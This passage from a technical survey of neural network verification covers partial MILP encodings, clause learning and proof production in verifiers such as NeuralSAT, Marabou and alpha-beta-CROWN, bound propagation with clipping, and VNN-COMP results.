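Another way to save time is to encode only some ReLUs exactly. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines a partial encoding in which the verifier picks a subset of the undecided ReLUs, enforces both phases exactly for these, and relaxes the rest. As with any relaxation, an UNSAT answer proves the property, but a solution may not be a real counterexample.

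Liao and colleagues use partial encodings to compute bounds for one neuron at a time, layer by layer. For each neuron, Gurobi finds the smallest and largest possible values using at most K binary variables, while every other undecided ReLU keeps its triangle. Each of these problems needs at most 2ᴷ LPs, so the worst-case total number of LPs grows exponentially with K but linearly with the number of neurons. The new bounds then tighten the triangles for later layers.

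To choose which ReLUs get binaries, Liao and colleagues first solve one LP with every ReLU relaxed. Suppose it maximises the value of a target neuron, and a ReLU in the layer before has input x, output y and weight w to the target. That ReLU's score is

w(y − max(0, x)),

the amount by which the target's value would fall if the ReLU's output were corrected. For example, if the LP returns x = 0 and y = 0.75 and the weight is 2, the score is 1.5. If the weight is negative, the LP already makes y as small as possible, so y = max(0, x) and the score is 0. For ReLUs one layer further back, the score follows the correction through the ReLUs in between.

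Liao and colleagues proved that the score is never smaller than the true improvement from making that one ReLU exact, so if a ReLU scores 0, making it alone exact can't improve the bound. An earlier rule multiplied the size of the weight by the width of the input range, so it could give a high score to a ReLU with a negative weight even when making that ReLU exact made no difference. In a test on one image, selecting ReLUs by the new score took 4 binary variables to match the accuracy that the earlier rule reached with 24.

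Additional binaries bring diminishing returns. Liao and colleagues measured this on the third layer of a small MNIST network, for a single image.

| Binary variables | Seconds | Average width of the neurons' ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 23 | 70.0 | 1.09 |

The first ten binary variables narrowed the ranges by 0.39 and the next ten by 0.23, and each group took about 20 seconds. The last three took another 28 seconds and narrowed the ranges by only about 0.05.

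Their verifier, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial encodings only on the images still undecided. Liao and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN alone, limited to 2,000 seconds, and with Refined β-CROWN, which computes accurate bounds for early neurons with full mixed-integer encodings before splitting. The table gives the percentage of 100 images left undecided and the average time per image.

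| Network | α,β-CROWN | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 50% (1,002 s) | too large | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 16,634 ReLUs | 20% (373 s) | too large | 11% (417 s) |

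Liao and colleagues chose these six networks because they are hard for α,β-CROWN. On a seventh network, which was much larger and trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN decided every image in about 2 seconds, leaving none for the partial encodings to resolve.

On the 5 × 100 network, a full mixed-integer encoding, with a binary variable for every undecided ReLU, proved 40% of the images robust and took 6,100 seconds on average. Hybrid MILP proved 77%. The choice of binary variables doesn't explain the whole difference, since Refined β-CROWN, which doesn't use partial encodings, left as many images undecided as Hybrid MILP. Hybrid MILP and Refined β-CROWN both compute accurate bounds for the early layers before they try to prove the property, which probably accounts for much of the gain. The partial encodings halved the time on this network and made the approach feasible on networks too large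 for Refined β-CROWN.

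## What is lost when the case splits are hidden from the Boolean search?

When a verifier refutes a branch of its search tree, it has found a combination of phases that cannot occur. Most branch-and-bound verifiers keep no record of why the branch failed. SAT solvers record the reason as a new clause, which greatly reduces the size of their search trees. A neural network verifier can use this technique, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), only if its Boolean engine has variables for the phases.

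### How a solver learns a clause

In the earlier |x| network, with x in [0, 1] and z in [0.5, 1], the first ReLU cannot be inactive, so a solver can learn the clause "the first ReLU is active", which removes two of the four phase combinations at once.

In a larger network a failed branch contains many decisions, and the solver has to work out which of them caused the failure. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with five ReLUs. Suppose the solver already has these clauses, written here as rules:

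- If ReLU 1 is active, ReLU 2 is active.
- If ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive, ReLU 3 is active.
- If ReLU 2 is active, ReLU 4 is active.
- ReLUs 3 and 4 are not both active.

The solver's third decision made ReLU 5 inactive, and its sixth makes ReLU 1 active. The rules then force ReLUs 2, 3 and 4 to be active, which breaks the last rule. To find the cause, the solver starts from the broken rule and replaces each forced phase with the phases that forced it, until only "ReLU 1 active" and "ReLU 5 inactive" remain. It adds the clause "ReLU 1 is inactive or ReLU 5 is active" and returns to the point just after its third decision, dropping the fourth and fifth decisions, which had nothing to do with the conflict. ReLU 5 is still inactive there, so the new clause forces ReLU 1 to be inactive.

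Modern SAT solvers also restart from time to time. They discard all their decisions, keep the learned clauses and try the variables in a different order.

A clause that lists every decision on a failed branch prunes nothing elsewhere in the same search tree. Every other branch made the opposite decision about the ReLU where the two separated, so it already satisfies the clause. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that such a constraint is useless unless the solver shortens it or applies it in a different tree.

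### Phases without variables

A SAT engine builds clauses from literals, which are Boolean variables or their negations. Reluplex represents each ReLU as a single atom, ReLU(b, f), which is true in every solution, so no literal describes the ReLU's phase until the solver splits on it. Suppose the bounds imply that ReLU 2 must be active whenever ReLU 1 is. The theory solver can use this on the current branch, but the SAT engine cannot store it as a clause while ReLU 2 has no phase variable. Splitting on demand creates these variables only for the ReLUs the solver splits, so many ReLUs never get one.

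Reluplex and Planet, a verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in the same year, moved the disjunctions into the theory solver to avoid the combinatorial explosion in general-purpose SMT solvers. Duong and colleagues argue that this works up to a point but scales badly to large networks, because it gives up clause learning, restarts and theory propagation, in which the theory solver sends the Boolean engine the phases it has deduced.

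The criticism is too sweeping, because Reluplex did analyse conflicts and could undo several splits at once by back-jumping. However, it used each explanation only once, to back-jump, rather than keeping it as a learned clause for the rest of the search. Planet did infer conflict clauses, but it needed additional LP calls to find them.

### NeuralSAT

Duong and colleagues built a verifier called NeuralSAT that returns the phases to the Boolean engine. Each ReLU gets one variable, true for active and false for inactive, and the initial clauses state only that each ReLU is one or the other. The arithmetic stays in the theory solver, which does three things after each decision:

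1. An LP solver checks whether the constraints for the chosen phases contradict each other.
2. Bound propagation, a fast way of passing bounds from layer to layer, checks whether the output can still violate the property.
3. If the new bounds settle the phase of any other ReLU, the theory solver reports that phase to the Boolean engine.

SMT researchers usually consider it inefficient to report every such deduction, but here it added only about 4% to the running time on average.

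A small network shows the steps. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], its ReLUs are

y₃ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) and y₄ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and its output is −y₃ + y₄ − 1. The query asks whether the output can be positive. NeuralSAT first makes y₄ inactive. The output is then at most −1, so NeuralSAT learns the clause "y₄ is active". With y₄ active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, which makes x₂ at least 0 and the input of y₃ at least 0.5. So y₃ is active too, and the output equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5. The contradiction depends on no decision, so the answer is UNSAT.

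The example shows how the parts work together, but it doesn't show that clause learning saves any work, because an ordinary case split on y₄ with the same bounds would close the same two branches.

### What the NeuralSAT experiments measured

Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022 and on 60 harder image-classification problems of their own. They excluded any problem from the new set that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, solved within 20 seconds. The five benchmarks contain 453 problems known to be UNSAT and 136 known to be SAT. A dash means a tool did not work on the hard problems.

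| Verifier | UNSAT proved | Counterexamples found | Hard problems proved (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 452 | 133 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 411 | 136 | 58 |
| MN-BaB | 367 | 116 | 47 |
| nnenum | 228 | 78 | – |
| Marabou, 2021 version | 173 | 66 | – |
| Marabou, 2022 version | 126 | 63 | – |

NeuralSAT came second even though it was a prototype that had not been tuned for each benchmark, whereas α,β-CROWN had been. NeuralSAT found every known counterexample, but it runs two attack programs before its search begins, so this result may not be due to the clauses.

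Marabou could not handle the three benchmarks with large networks. On the two with small networks, its 2021 version solved 239 problems and NeuralSAT solved 241. Duong and colleagues treat NeuralSAT's lead as evidence for clause learning. The comparison shows that NeuralSAT's design copes with larger networks, but bound propagation on a graphics processor could explain that without learned clauses.

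The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning either, because both versions learned clauses and only restarts differed. On the 60 hard problems, NeuralSAT proved 58 with restarts and 38 without them, and restarts lowered the median number of decisions by 9%. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would achieve little without the learned clauses, since the solver would only repeat its search in another order. This is plausible, and it fits the observation that a clause listing a whole branch becomes useful in a new tree, but they did not test it. Without restarts, NeuralSAT proved fewer hard problems than MN-BaB, which learns no clauses.

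They also report that in the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause had 16 literals and so blocked 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments. A 16-literal clause blocks one in 65,536 of all assignments in a network of any size.

### Proof trees

To learn short clauses, a verifier must identify which decisions a contradiction depends on, and it can get this information from a proof. A proof of UNSAT for a neural network is a tree with the same structure as the verifier's search, with one internal node for each case split. At every leaf, the linear constraints contradict each other, and a list of numbers called a Farkas certificate shows why.

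The certificate contains a multiplier for each equation in the tableau. A proof checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a single equation whose right-hand side is 0. It then uses the variables' bounds to calculate the largest possible value of the left-hand side. If this value is negative, no solution exists.

In the |x| network, the output equation is f₁ + f₂ − z = 0. On the branch where the first ReLU is inactive, f₁ is at most 0. Since x is never negative, the second ReLU's input −x is at most 0, so f₂ is at most 0 too. The query requires z to be at least 0.5, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0, which makes the branch UNSAT. The bound on f₂ follows from the properties of a ReLU, not from the linear equations, so the proof needs a separate lemma for it. Only the bound on f₁ depends on a split, so the solver can learn the one-literal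 clause "the first ReLU is active".

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such proofs to Marabou. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of almost 13,000 per query. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. It rejected a total of 77 leaves in the other 16, probably because of rounding errors. A separate check with an SMT solver confirmed that these leaves were UNSAT, so Marabou's results were correct even though parts of its proofs were not.

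### Removing what a proof does not need

Proofs of this size can exhaust a computer's memory. Marabou records every lemma as soon as it derives it, including many that never contribute to a contradiction. Isac and colleagues remove these by working backwards from each leaf, keeping only the lemmas that supply a bound for the leaf's certificate and the lemmas those depend on, directly or indirectly.

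They can also drop some lemmas that the certificate does use. Suppose that in the example above f₂ had an upper bound of 0.3 before a lemma lowered it to 0. With the old bound, the left-hand side is at most 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is still negative, so the proof does not need the lemma. One algorithm first removes the lemmas with the smallest effect on the sum. Another starts with those that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of these may make many others unnecessary.

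The table gives the results on 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 16 GB of memory and five hours per query. Proof size counts the certificates for leaves and lemmas, and the averages cover the queries that every method solved.

| Method | Average proof size | Average checking time | UNSAT queries solved | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original proofs | 302,021 | 66.4 s | 82 | 57 |
| Remove unused lemmas | 59,231 | 8.7 s | 107 | 0 |
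| Also drop lemmas with the smallest effect | 52,890 | 7.8 s | 104 | 11 |
| Also drop lemmas with the most dependencies | 53,145 | 8.2 s | 96 | 20 |

Removing unused lemmas gave most of the reduction in proof size and solved the most queries. The more thorough algorithms produced slightly smaller proofs but ran out of memory more often. Across six benchmarks, the last method in the table reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by about 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on five of the benchmarks and slightly less time on the sixth.

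The number of splits still limits how small a proof can be, because every leaf needs its own certificate. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose verifying a smaller network made by merging similar neurons. A second proof would show that the smaller network covers all the behaviour of the original. They expect shorter proofs but have not yet measured any.

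### Clause learning in Marabou

The information used to shorten a proof can also shorten a clause. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. CaDiCaL chooses the phases and Marabou acts as the theory solver. Whenever Marabou refutes a branch, PICID analyses the proof, finds the splits the contradiction depends on and gives CaDiCaL a clause containing only those.

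This addresses much of the criticism from Duong and colleagues, and Marabou's developers had been working towards it for some time. Wu and colleagues described Marabou 2.0's rewritten code for saving and restoring the solver's state as a milestone towards full clause learning. *DeepCDCL* (2024) had already combined Marabou with the SAT solver in Z3. *DeepCDCL* used Gurobi to search for the constraints responsible for each contradiction, and ran this search in a separate thread to avoid delaying verification. PICID doesn't need this search because Marabou produces the certificate when it refutes the branch.

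PICID also writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so an independent program called Carcara can check them with exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong answer in the tests, and its proof helped identify the steps that might have caused the error. The proofs do not cover Marabou's preprocessing, so a mistake there could still go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues report that PICID clearly outperformed both an existing neural network verifier and an SMT solver that produce comparable proofs. This comparison covers only slower, more reliable tools, so it is little evidence of how PICID would perform against α,β-CROWN.

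### Refuted branches as linear cuts

A verifier can also record a conflict without a SAT solver. Zhou and colleagues turn each refuted branch into a linear inequality and add it to the relaxation, a method they call BICCOS. It uses the 0-or-1 variable z of the mixed-integer encoding, which is 1 when a ReLU is active. If ReLUs 1 and 3 cannot both be inactive, the inequality is

z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

In general, let P be the set of ReLUs that the refuted branch made active, and N the set it made inactive. The cut is

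Σ zᵢ over i in P, minus Σ zᵢ over i in N ≤ |P| − 1.

When z₁ and z₃ are whole numbers, this cut excludes the same combination as a learned clause. But it also excludes fractional values that a relaxation might allow, such as z₁ = z₃ = 0.4, so it can improve the bound even on a branch that has split on neither ReLU. A Boolean engine can deduce nothing from the corresponding clause until one of the two phases is fixed.

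Like the corresponding clause, a cut based on the whole branch is useless in the rest of the tree, so BICCOS shortens it. It ranks the branch's splits by how much each improved the bound, drops some that contributed little, and checks whether the remaining splits still prove the branch UNSAT. If they do, the remaining splits give a stronger cut, which BICCOS tries to shorten again. BICCOS also explores branches near the root first, because they contain fewer splits. Before the main search, it can grow several shallow trees with different split orders and collect cuts from all of them.

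Zhou and colleagues added BICCOS to α,β-CROWN and compared it with two methods from the same tool: β-CROWN, which uses no cuts, and GCP-CROWN, which takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver. The table shows how many properties each method proved and an upper limit on how many any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
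| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

BICCOS proved 363 properties across the four benchmarks, about 6% more than the 344 β-CROWN proved. The networks in the last three benchmarks are too large for the mixed-integer solver to supply useful cuts, so the gains there come from the refuted branches. On oval22, BICCOS also used the solver's cuts. With only its basic cuts from refuted branches, it proved 22 properties there, fewer than GCP-CROWN. The largest improvement was on a CIFAR-10 network, where β-CROWN proved 47.5% of the images robust, GCP-CROWN 49% and BICCOS 54.5%.

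These results are better evidence that recording conflicts helps than the NeuralSAT ablation is, because the branch-and-bound algorithm and the splitting rule stay the same. They also suggest that a fast verifier can achieve most of the performance without conflict learning.

### Learning before a branch fails

Solvers normally learn clauses only after reaching a contradiction. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) instead tests every undecided ReLU before the search begins. The verifier fixes the ReLU as active, runs a fast bound computation, and then does the same with the ReLU inactive. If one phase is impossible, the verifier records the other as a fact. If a phase forces another ReLU into one phase, it records that implication.

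In the |x| example, this test would rule out an inactive first ReLU before the verifier made any split. The implications also help shorten later conflicts. Suppose a refuted branch made ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 active, and the verifier has already established that ReLU 2 is active whenever ReLU 1 is. The conflict then needs to include only ReLUs 1 and 3, so it excludes a quarter of all phase combinations instead of an eighth.

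Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN, where it shortens the clauses from PICID and the cuts from BICCOS. They report proving up to 34% more instances UNSAT. This is the maximum over their tests, so a typical improvement may be much smaller.

### Reusing conflicts in related queries

People often run many similar verification queries on the same network. To find the largest change that an image classifier tolerates, for example, they repeat the robustness query with different limits on the change. Verifiers usually start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to keep conflicts from earlier queries and check them with CaDiCaL.

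A conflict remains valid when the new query refines the old one. Both queries must concern the same network, and the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs must each lie inside the old ones. If no input in the larger region produces a certain combination of phases and a forbidden output, no input in the smaller region does either. The reverse does not always hold, so a conflict learned for pixel changes of up to 0.1 is valid for changes of up to 0.05 but may not be valid for changes of up to 0.2.

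Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the table, a "use" means an inherited conflict closed a branch or fixed a phase.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded per task | Uses per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the robustness radius of a digit image | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Verify a spacecraft docking controller by splitting its input region | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
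| Find a minimal set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classification | 848.5 pixels | 844.2 pixels | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The first task covered 1,000 images. The verifier searches for the radius by repeatedly halving an interval, and each query reuses conflicts only from queries with a larger radius. Reusing conflicts made the search 1.35 times faster on average.

In the docking task, the verifier halves the input region whenever a query times out, and it reuses everything it learned from the original region on both halves. This reuse gave an average speed-up of 1.92 times. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 of the 680 queries because those queries needed no input splitting and so had nothing to reuse. Marabou solved each within the first time limit of 5 seconds, so including them would hardly change the result.

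The third task benefited least. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that a later query could reuse, and even for these the final sets of pixels were almost the same size. The method reached small sets sooner once the search had run for about 20 seconds, but before that, recording conflicts sometimes made it slightly slower.

Marabou used only a few of the recorded conflicts, but a conflict that closes a branch near the root can spare the solver from searching a large subtree. Each related query also starts a new search tree, so even a conflict that lists every split on its branch can prune part of the new tree.

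## Why do verifiers based on bound propagation split so often?

Bound propagation computes a range for every neuron in a network without an LP solver. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, which has won each of the last four rounds of VNN-COMP. The ranges are often too loose to prove a property on the first pass, so the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part again. Splitting many times is practical because a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of parts at once.

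### Two lines for each ReLU

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both in [−1, 1], two ReLUs and one output F:

y₁ = max(0, x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), F = y₁ − y₂ + 1.4.

The property is that F is always positive. It holds, since the smallest value F can take is 0.4.

The crudest method passes ranges forward through the network. Here y₁ lies in [0, 1] and y₂ in [0, 2], so F is at least 0 − 2 + 1.4 = −0.6, which is too weak to prove the property. This bound combines y₁ = 0 with y₂ = 2, which never occur together, because y₂ is 2 only when x₁ is 1, and y₁ is then 1.

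Backward linear bound propagation keeps track of such links. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the procedure. For an undecided ReLU y = max(0, a), whose input a lies between l and u, the verifier uses one lower line and one upper line:

αa ≤ y ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The verifier then works back from the output. Since y₁ has a positive weight in F, a lower bound on F needs the lower line for y₁. The weight of y₂ is negative, so y₂ needs its upper line, which is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 because its input ranges from −2 to 2. Substituting both lines gives

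F ≥ αx₁ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 + 1.4 = (α − ½)x₁ − ½x₂ + 0.4.

The expression is now linear in the inputs alone, so we can find its minimum over the box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression smaller. With α = 0 or α = 1 the minimum is −0.6, no better than before. With α = ½ the x₁ term disappears and the minimum rises to −0.1. The α in the verifier's name refers to these slopes, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent, taking small steps intended to raise the bound.

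In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. To draw the lines for a ReLU, it first needs the range of that ReLU's input, which it can compute by starting the same procedure at that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

The best bound in the example is still negative. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the upper line allows y₂ = 1.5, although the ReLU returns 1, and no choice of α changes this. An LP with the triangle relaxation would also give a bound of −0.1, so the verifier has to split.

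### Adding a phase to the bound

Suppose the verifier splits on the first ReLU. On the active side y₁ = x₁, and the bound becomes

F ≥ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 0.4.

The formula's minimum over the box is −0.6, which is worse than before the split. This minimum occurs at x₁ = −1, where the first ReLU is inactive, because the formula uses the equation for the active phase but leaves out the condition x₁ ≥ 0.

β-CROWN, the part of the verifier that handles phase splits, restores the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. It subtracts βx₁ from the bound:

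F ≥ (½ − β)x₁ − ½x₂ + 0.4.

Wherever x₁ ≥ 0, the subtracted amount is nonnegative, so the new expression is never larger than the old one and remains a valid lower bound on the active side. Its minimum over the whole box is −0.1 with β = ½ but falls back to −0.6 with β = 1.

Each split adds a multiplier. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent and stop at any step. An LP solver would enforce x₁ ≥ 0 as an explicit constraint, whereas bound propagation only adds one term to a formula it already evaluates.

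The active side is back at −0.1, and the inactive side also reaches −0.1 with the right multiplier. The split doesn't improve the bound because the error comes from the upper line for y₂, which the split doesn't change.

### Splitting a ReLU or splitting the input

The verifier can instead split on the second ReLU, or cut the range of an input in half and treat each half as a new problem. The table gives the best lower bound on F for each half.

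| Split | Bounds on the two halves | Proves F > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU, keeping the old ranges | −0.1 and −0.1 | no |
| Second ReLU, keeping the old ranges | 0.4 (active) and 1.4 (inactive) | yes |
| Input x₁ at 0, recomputing the ranges | 0.07 (x₁ ≥ 0) and 0.4 (x₁ ≤ 0) | yes |
| Input x₂ at 0, recomputing the ranges | 0.07 (x₂ ≥ 0) and 0.73 (x₂ ≤ 0) | yes |

Splitting on the second ReLU works because it replaces the inaccurate upper line by an exact equation.

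The splits in the first and third rows both cut the input square along the line x₁ = 0, but only the input split succeeds. After an input split, the verifier recomputes the range of every neuron on the smaller box. With x₁ in [0, 1], the second ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, which lowers the upper line for y₂.

Verifiers usually keep the old ranges after a phase split because recomputing them takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a full recomputation can take 10 seconds for a single subproblem.

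Phase splitting must end, because U undecided ReLUs allow at most 2ᵁ phase combinations. If better bounds settle ten more ReLUs, this worst case shrinks by a factor of 1,024. Input splitting has no such limit, but it works for any activation function and keeps every region a box, on which bounds are easy to compute. The earlier results for ACAS Xu and the binarised digit classifier suggest that input splitting suits networks with few inputs.

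Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the size of each input's coefficient in the lower bound by the width of that input's range, then splits the input with the largest product. In the example, the best bound before any split is 0.4 − ½x₂, so the rule picks x₂. They usually prefer this rule to splitting the widest range, but note that it does not always do better.

### How often is a split necessary?

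SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, shows roughly how far a verifier gets without splitting. It runs an attack program to look for counterexamples, then does a single round of bound propagation with tuned slopes. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Most of the proofs therefore seem to need splits or some other refinement. The comparison overstates this need somewhat, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and may have run out of time on some large networks.

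The number of splits also depends on how the network is encoded, as well as on the bounds and the function it computes. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied 120 of the competition's problems, rewrites a network so that some ReLUs with a settled phase become undecided, without changing the function the network computes. This doesn't affect whether the property is true, but it makes the property harder to prove.

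### Why many cheap splits can be faster

As with a mixed-integer solver, the running time depends on the number of subproblems and the time each takes, but on a GPU it also depends on how many run at once. In an example with invented numbers, a verifier that solves 1,000 subproblems one after another at 0.1 seconds each needs 100 seconds. A verifier with looser bounds might create 100,000 subproblems, but if a GPU handles them in batches of 10,000 at 0.5 seconds per batch, the ten batches take 5 seconds.

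The calculation assumes full batches. A search starts with one subproblem and takes 14 rounds of splitting to produce more than 10,000, even if no subproblem closes early. A small search tree therefore gains much less from a GPU.

However, α,β-CROWN can process batches of tens of thousands of input regions, according to Li and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues report that on ACAS Xu it verified 138 properties in 281 seconds and created 7.2 million subproblems, or about 25,000 per second. In 2017, Reluplex made about four splits per second on the property about a distant, slower intruder. The difference in speed partly reflects different hardware and types of split, but it shows why a developer today may accept thousands of extra subproblems to avoid a slow step in each.

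Even when each split takes little computation, the exponential growth remains. Ladner and colleagues include a set of image classifiers trained to be robust, on which α,β-CROWN had attempted 60,000 robustness proofs with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of those for one wide network.

### Clipping away what is already proved

Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, reduces the number of subproblems by reusing bounds the verifier has already computed. In the example, the bound before any split was F ≥ 0.4 − ½x₂. This is positive wherever x₂ is below 0.8, so it already proves the property on nine tenths of the square. On the remaining strip, where x₂ is between 0.8 and 1, the second ReLU's input ranges from −0.2 to 2. A new pass of bound propagation there gives F ≥ 0.31, which completes the proof without a split.

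Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For each linear constraint, a short formula gives the smallest and largest values each input can still take, and the verifier shrinks the box to match. It then reuses the linear bounds stored for each neuron and only re-evaluates them on the smaller box. This takes 0.3 seconds on the network where a full recomputation took 10. The constraints can come from the output bound, as above, or from the phases chosen in earlier splits. In the first row of the earlier table, the condition x₁ ≥ 0 would shrink the box to the same half as the input split, and the active side would then close.

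A slanted constraint may leave the box unchanged. The condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 removes half of the square, but each input can still take every value from −1 to 1. A second method, complete clipping, handles such cases by applying the constraint directly to the range of a neuron. Suppose the input to a neuron in the next layer is at least 2x₁ + x₂, which can be as low as −3 on the full square. Subtracting β(x₁ + x₂), where β ≥ 0, gives the lower bound (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂. With β = 1, its minimum is −1, which is the exact minimum of 2x₁ + x₂ under the constraint.

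This is the multiplier from β-CROWN, but applied to neurons inside the network, where it had required too much computation in existing implementations. Zhou and colleagues reduced the computation by using the fact that, as β grows, the bound changes slope only where one of the coefficients becomes 0, in this case at β = 1 and β = 2. Their program sorts these points and picks the best one. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In their test, a round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten simplex iterations, and the bounds were about equally accurate.

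The next table shows results on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by input splitting: the stability of neural network controllers (lsnc), ACAS Xu, and networks used inside databases and video streaming (nn4sys). Each entry gives the total time in seconds, then the number of subproblems in millions.

| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 115 (142.3) | 281 (7.2) | 1,581 (4.4) |
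| Relaxed clipping before each split | 99 (92.4) | 151 (3.1) | 1,194 (2.7) |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 98 (66.4) | 150 (2.6) | 1,166 (2.3) |
| Complete clipping | 84 (5.3) | 169 (1.5) | 2,846 (2.1) |

The 96% reduction in subproblems that the paper highlights comes from lsnc, where the time fell by only 27%. Zhou and colleagues mark the first row as results from the 2024 competition, so its times may come from a different machine, and the other rows are safer to compare. On lsnc, using complete instead of relaxed clipping after each split created one-twelfth as many subproblems, but each took about 11 times as long, so the total time fell by 14%. On nn4sys, it removed only 7% of the subproblems and more than doubled the time. The number of proved properties rose by one on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

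Clipping helped more clearly on harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to verify the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, with a three-day limit. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time. With relaxed clipping, it finished after 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and with complete clipping, after 22 hours and 1.1 billion. For a larger region of states, it finished only with complete clipping, in 29 hours.

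Clipping also helps with phase splits. On four image benchmarks, run on the same hardware, it raised the number of properties proved by β-CROWN from 334 to 351. For BICCOS, which turns refuted branches into cuts, the number rose from 347 to 366. Both gains are about 5%. On a small vision transformer, whose softmax layers are not piecewise linear, clipping removed nearly 45% of the subproblems, halved the average time and raised the share of verified images from 59% to 61%.

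### What the competition rankings measure

Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN treat disjunctions differently, but their VNN-COMP rankings don't necessarily show which treatment works best. The table combines the 2024 results from *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), the 2025 results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 regular track results from Ladner and colleagues.

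| Round | Tools ranked | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 1st | 8th | 3rd |
| 2025 | 7 | 1st | 2nd | did not take part |
| 2026 | 13 | 1st | 4th | did not take part |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. NeuralSAT scored 1,725.5 and solved 2,637. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. It also combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues conclude that this combination performs best, as it did the year before.

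NeuralSAT's changes of rank are a reason not to draw further conclusions from the table. It searches with learned clauses, and its rise from worst to second best in one year doesn't mean that this design became that much better. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, so if the listing is accurate, its drop from second to fourth reflects the competitors, the benchmarks and the scoring.

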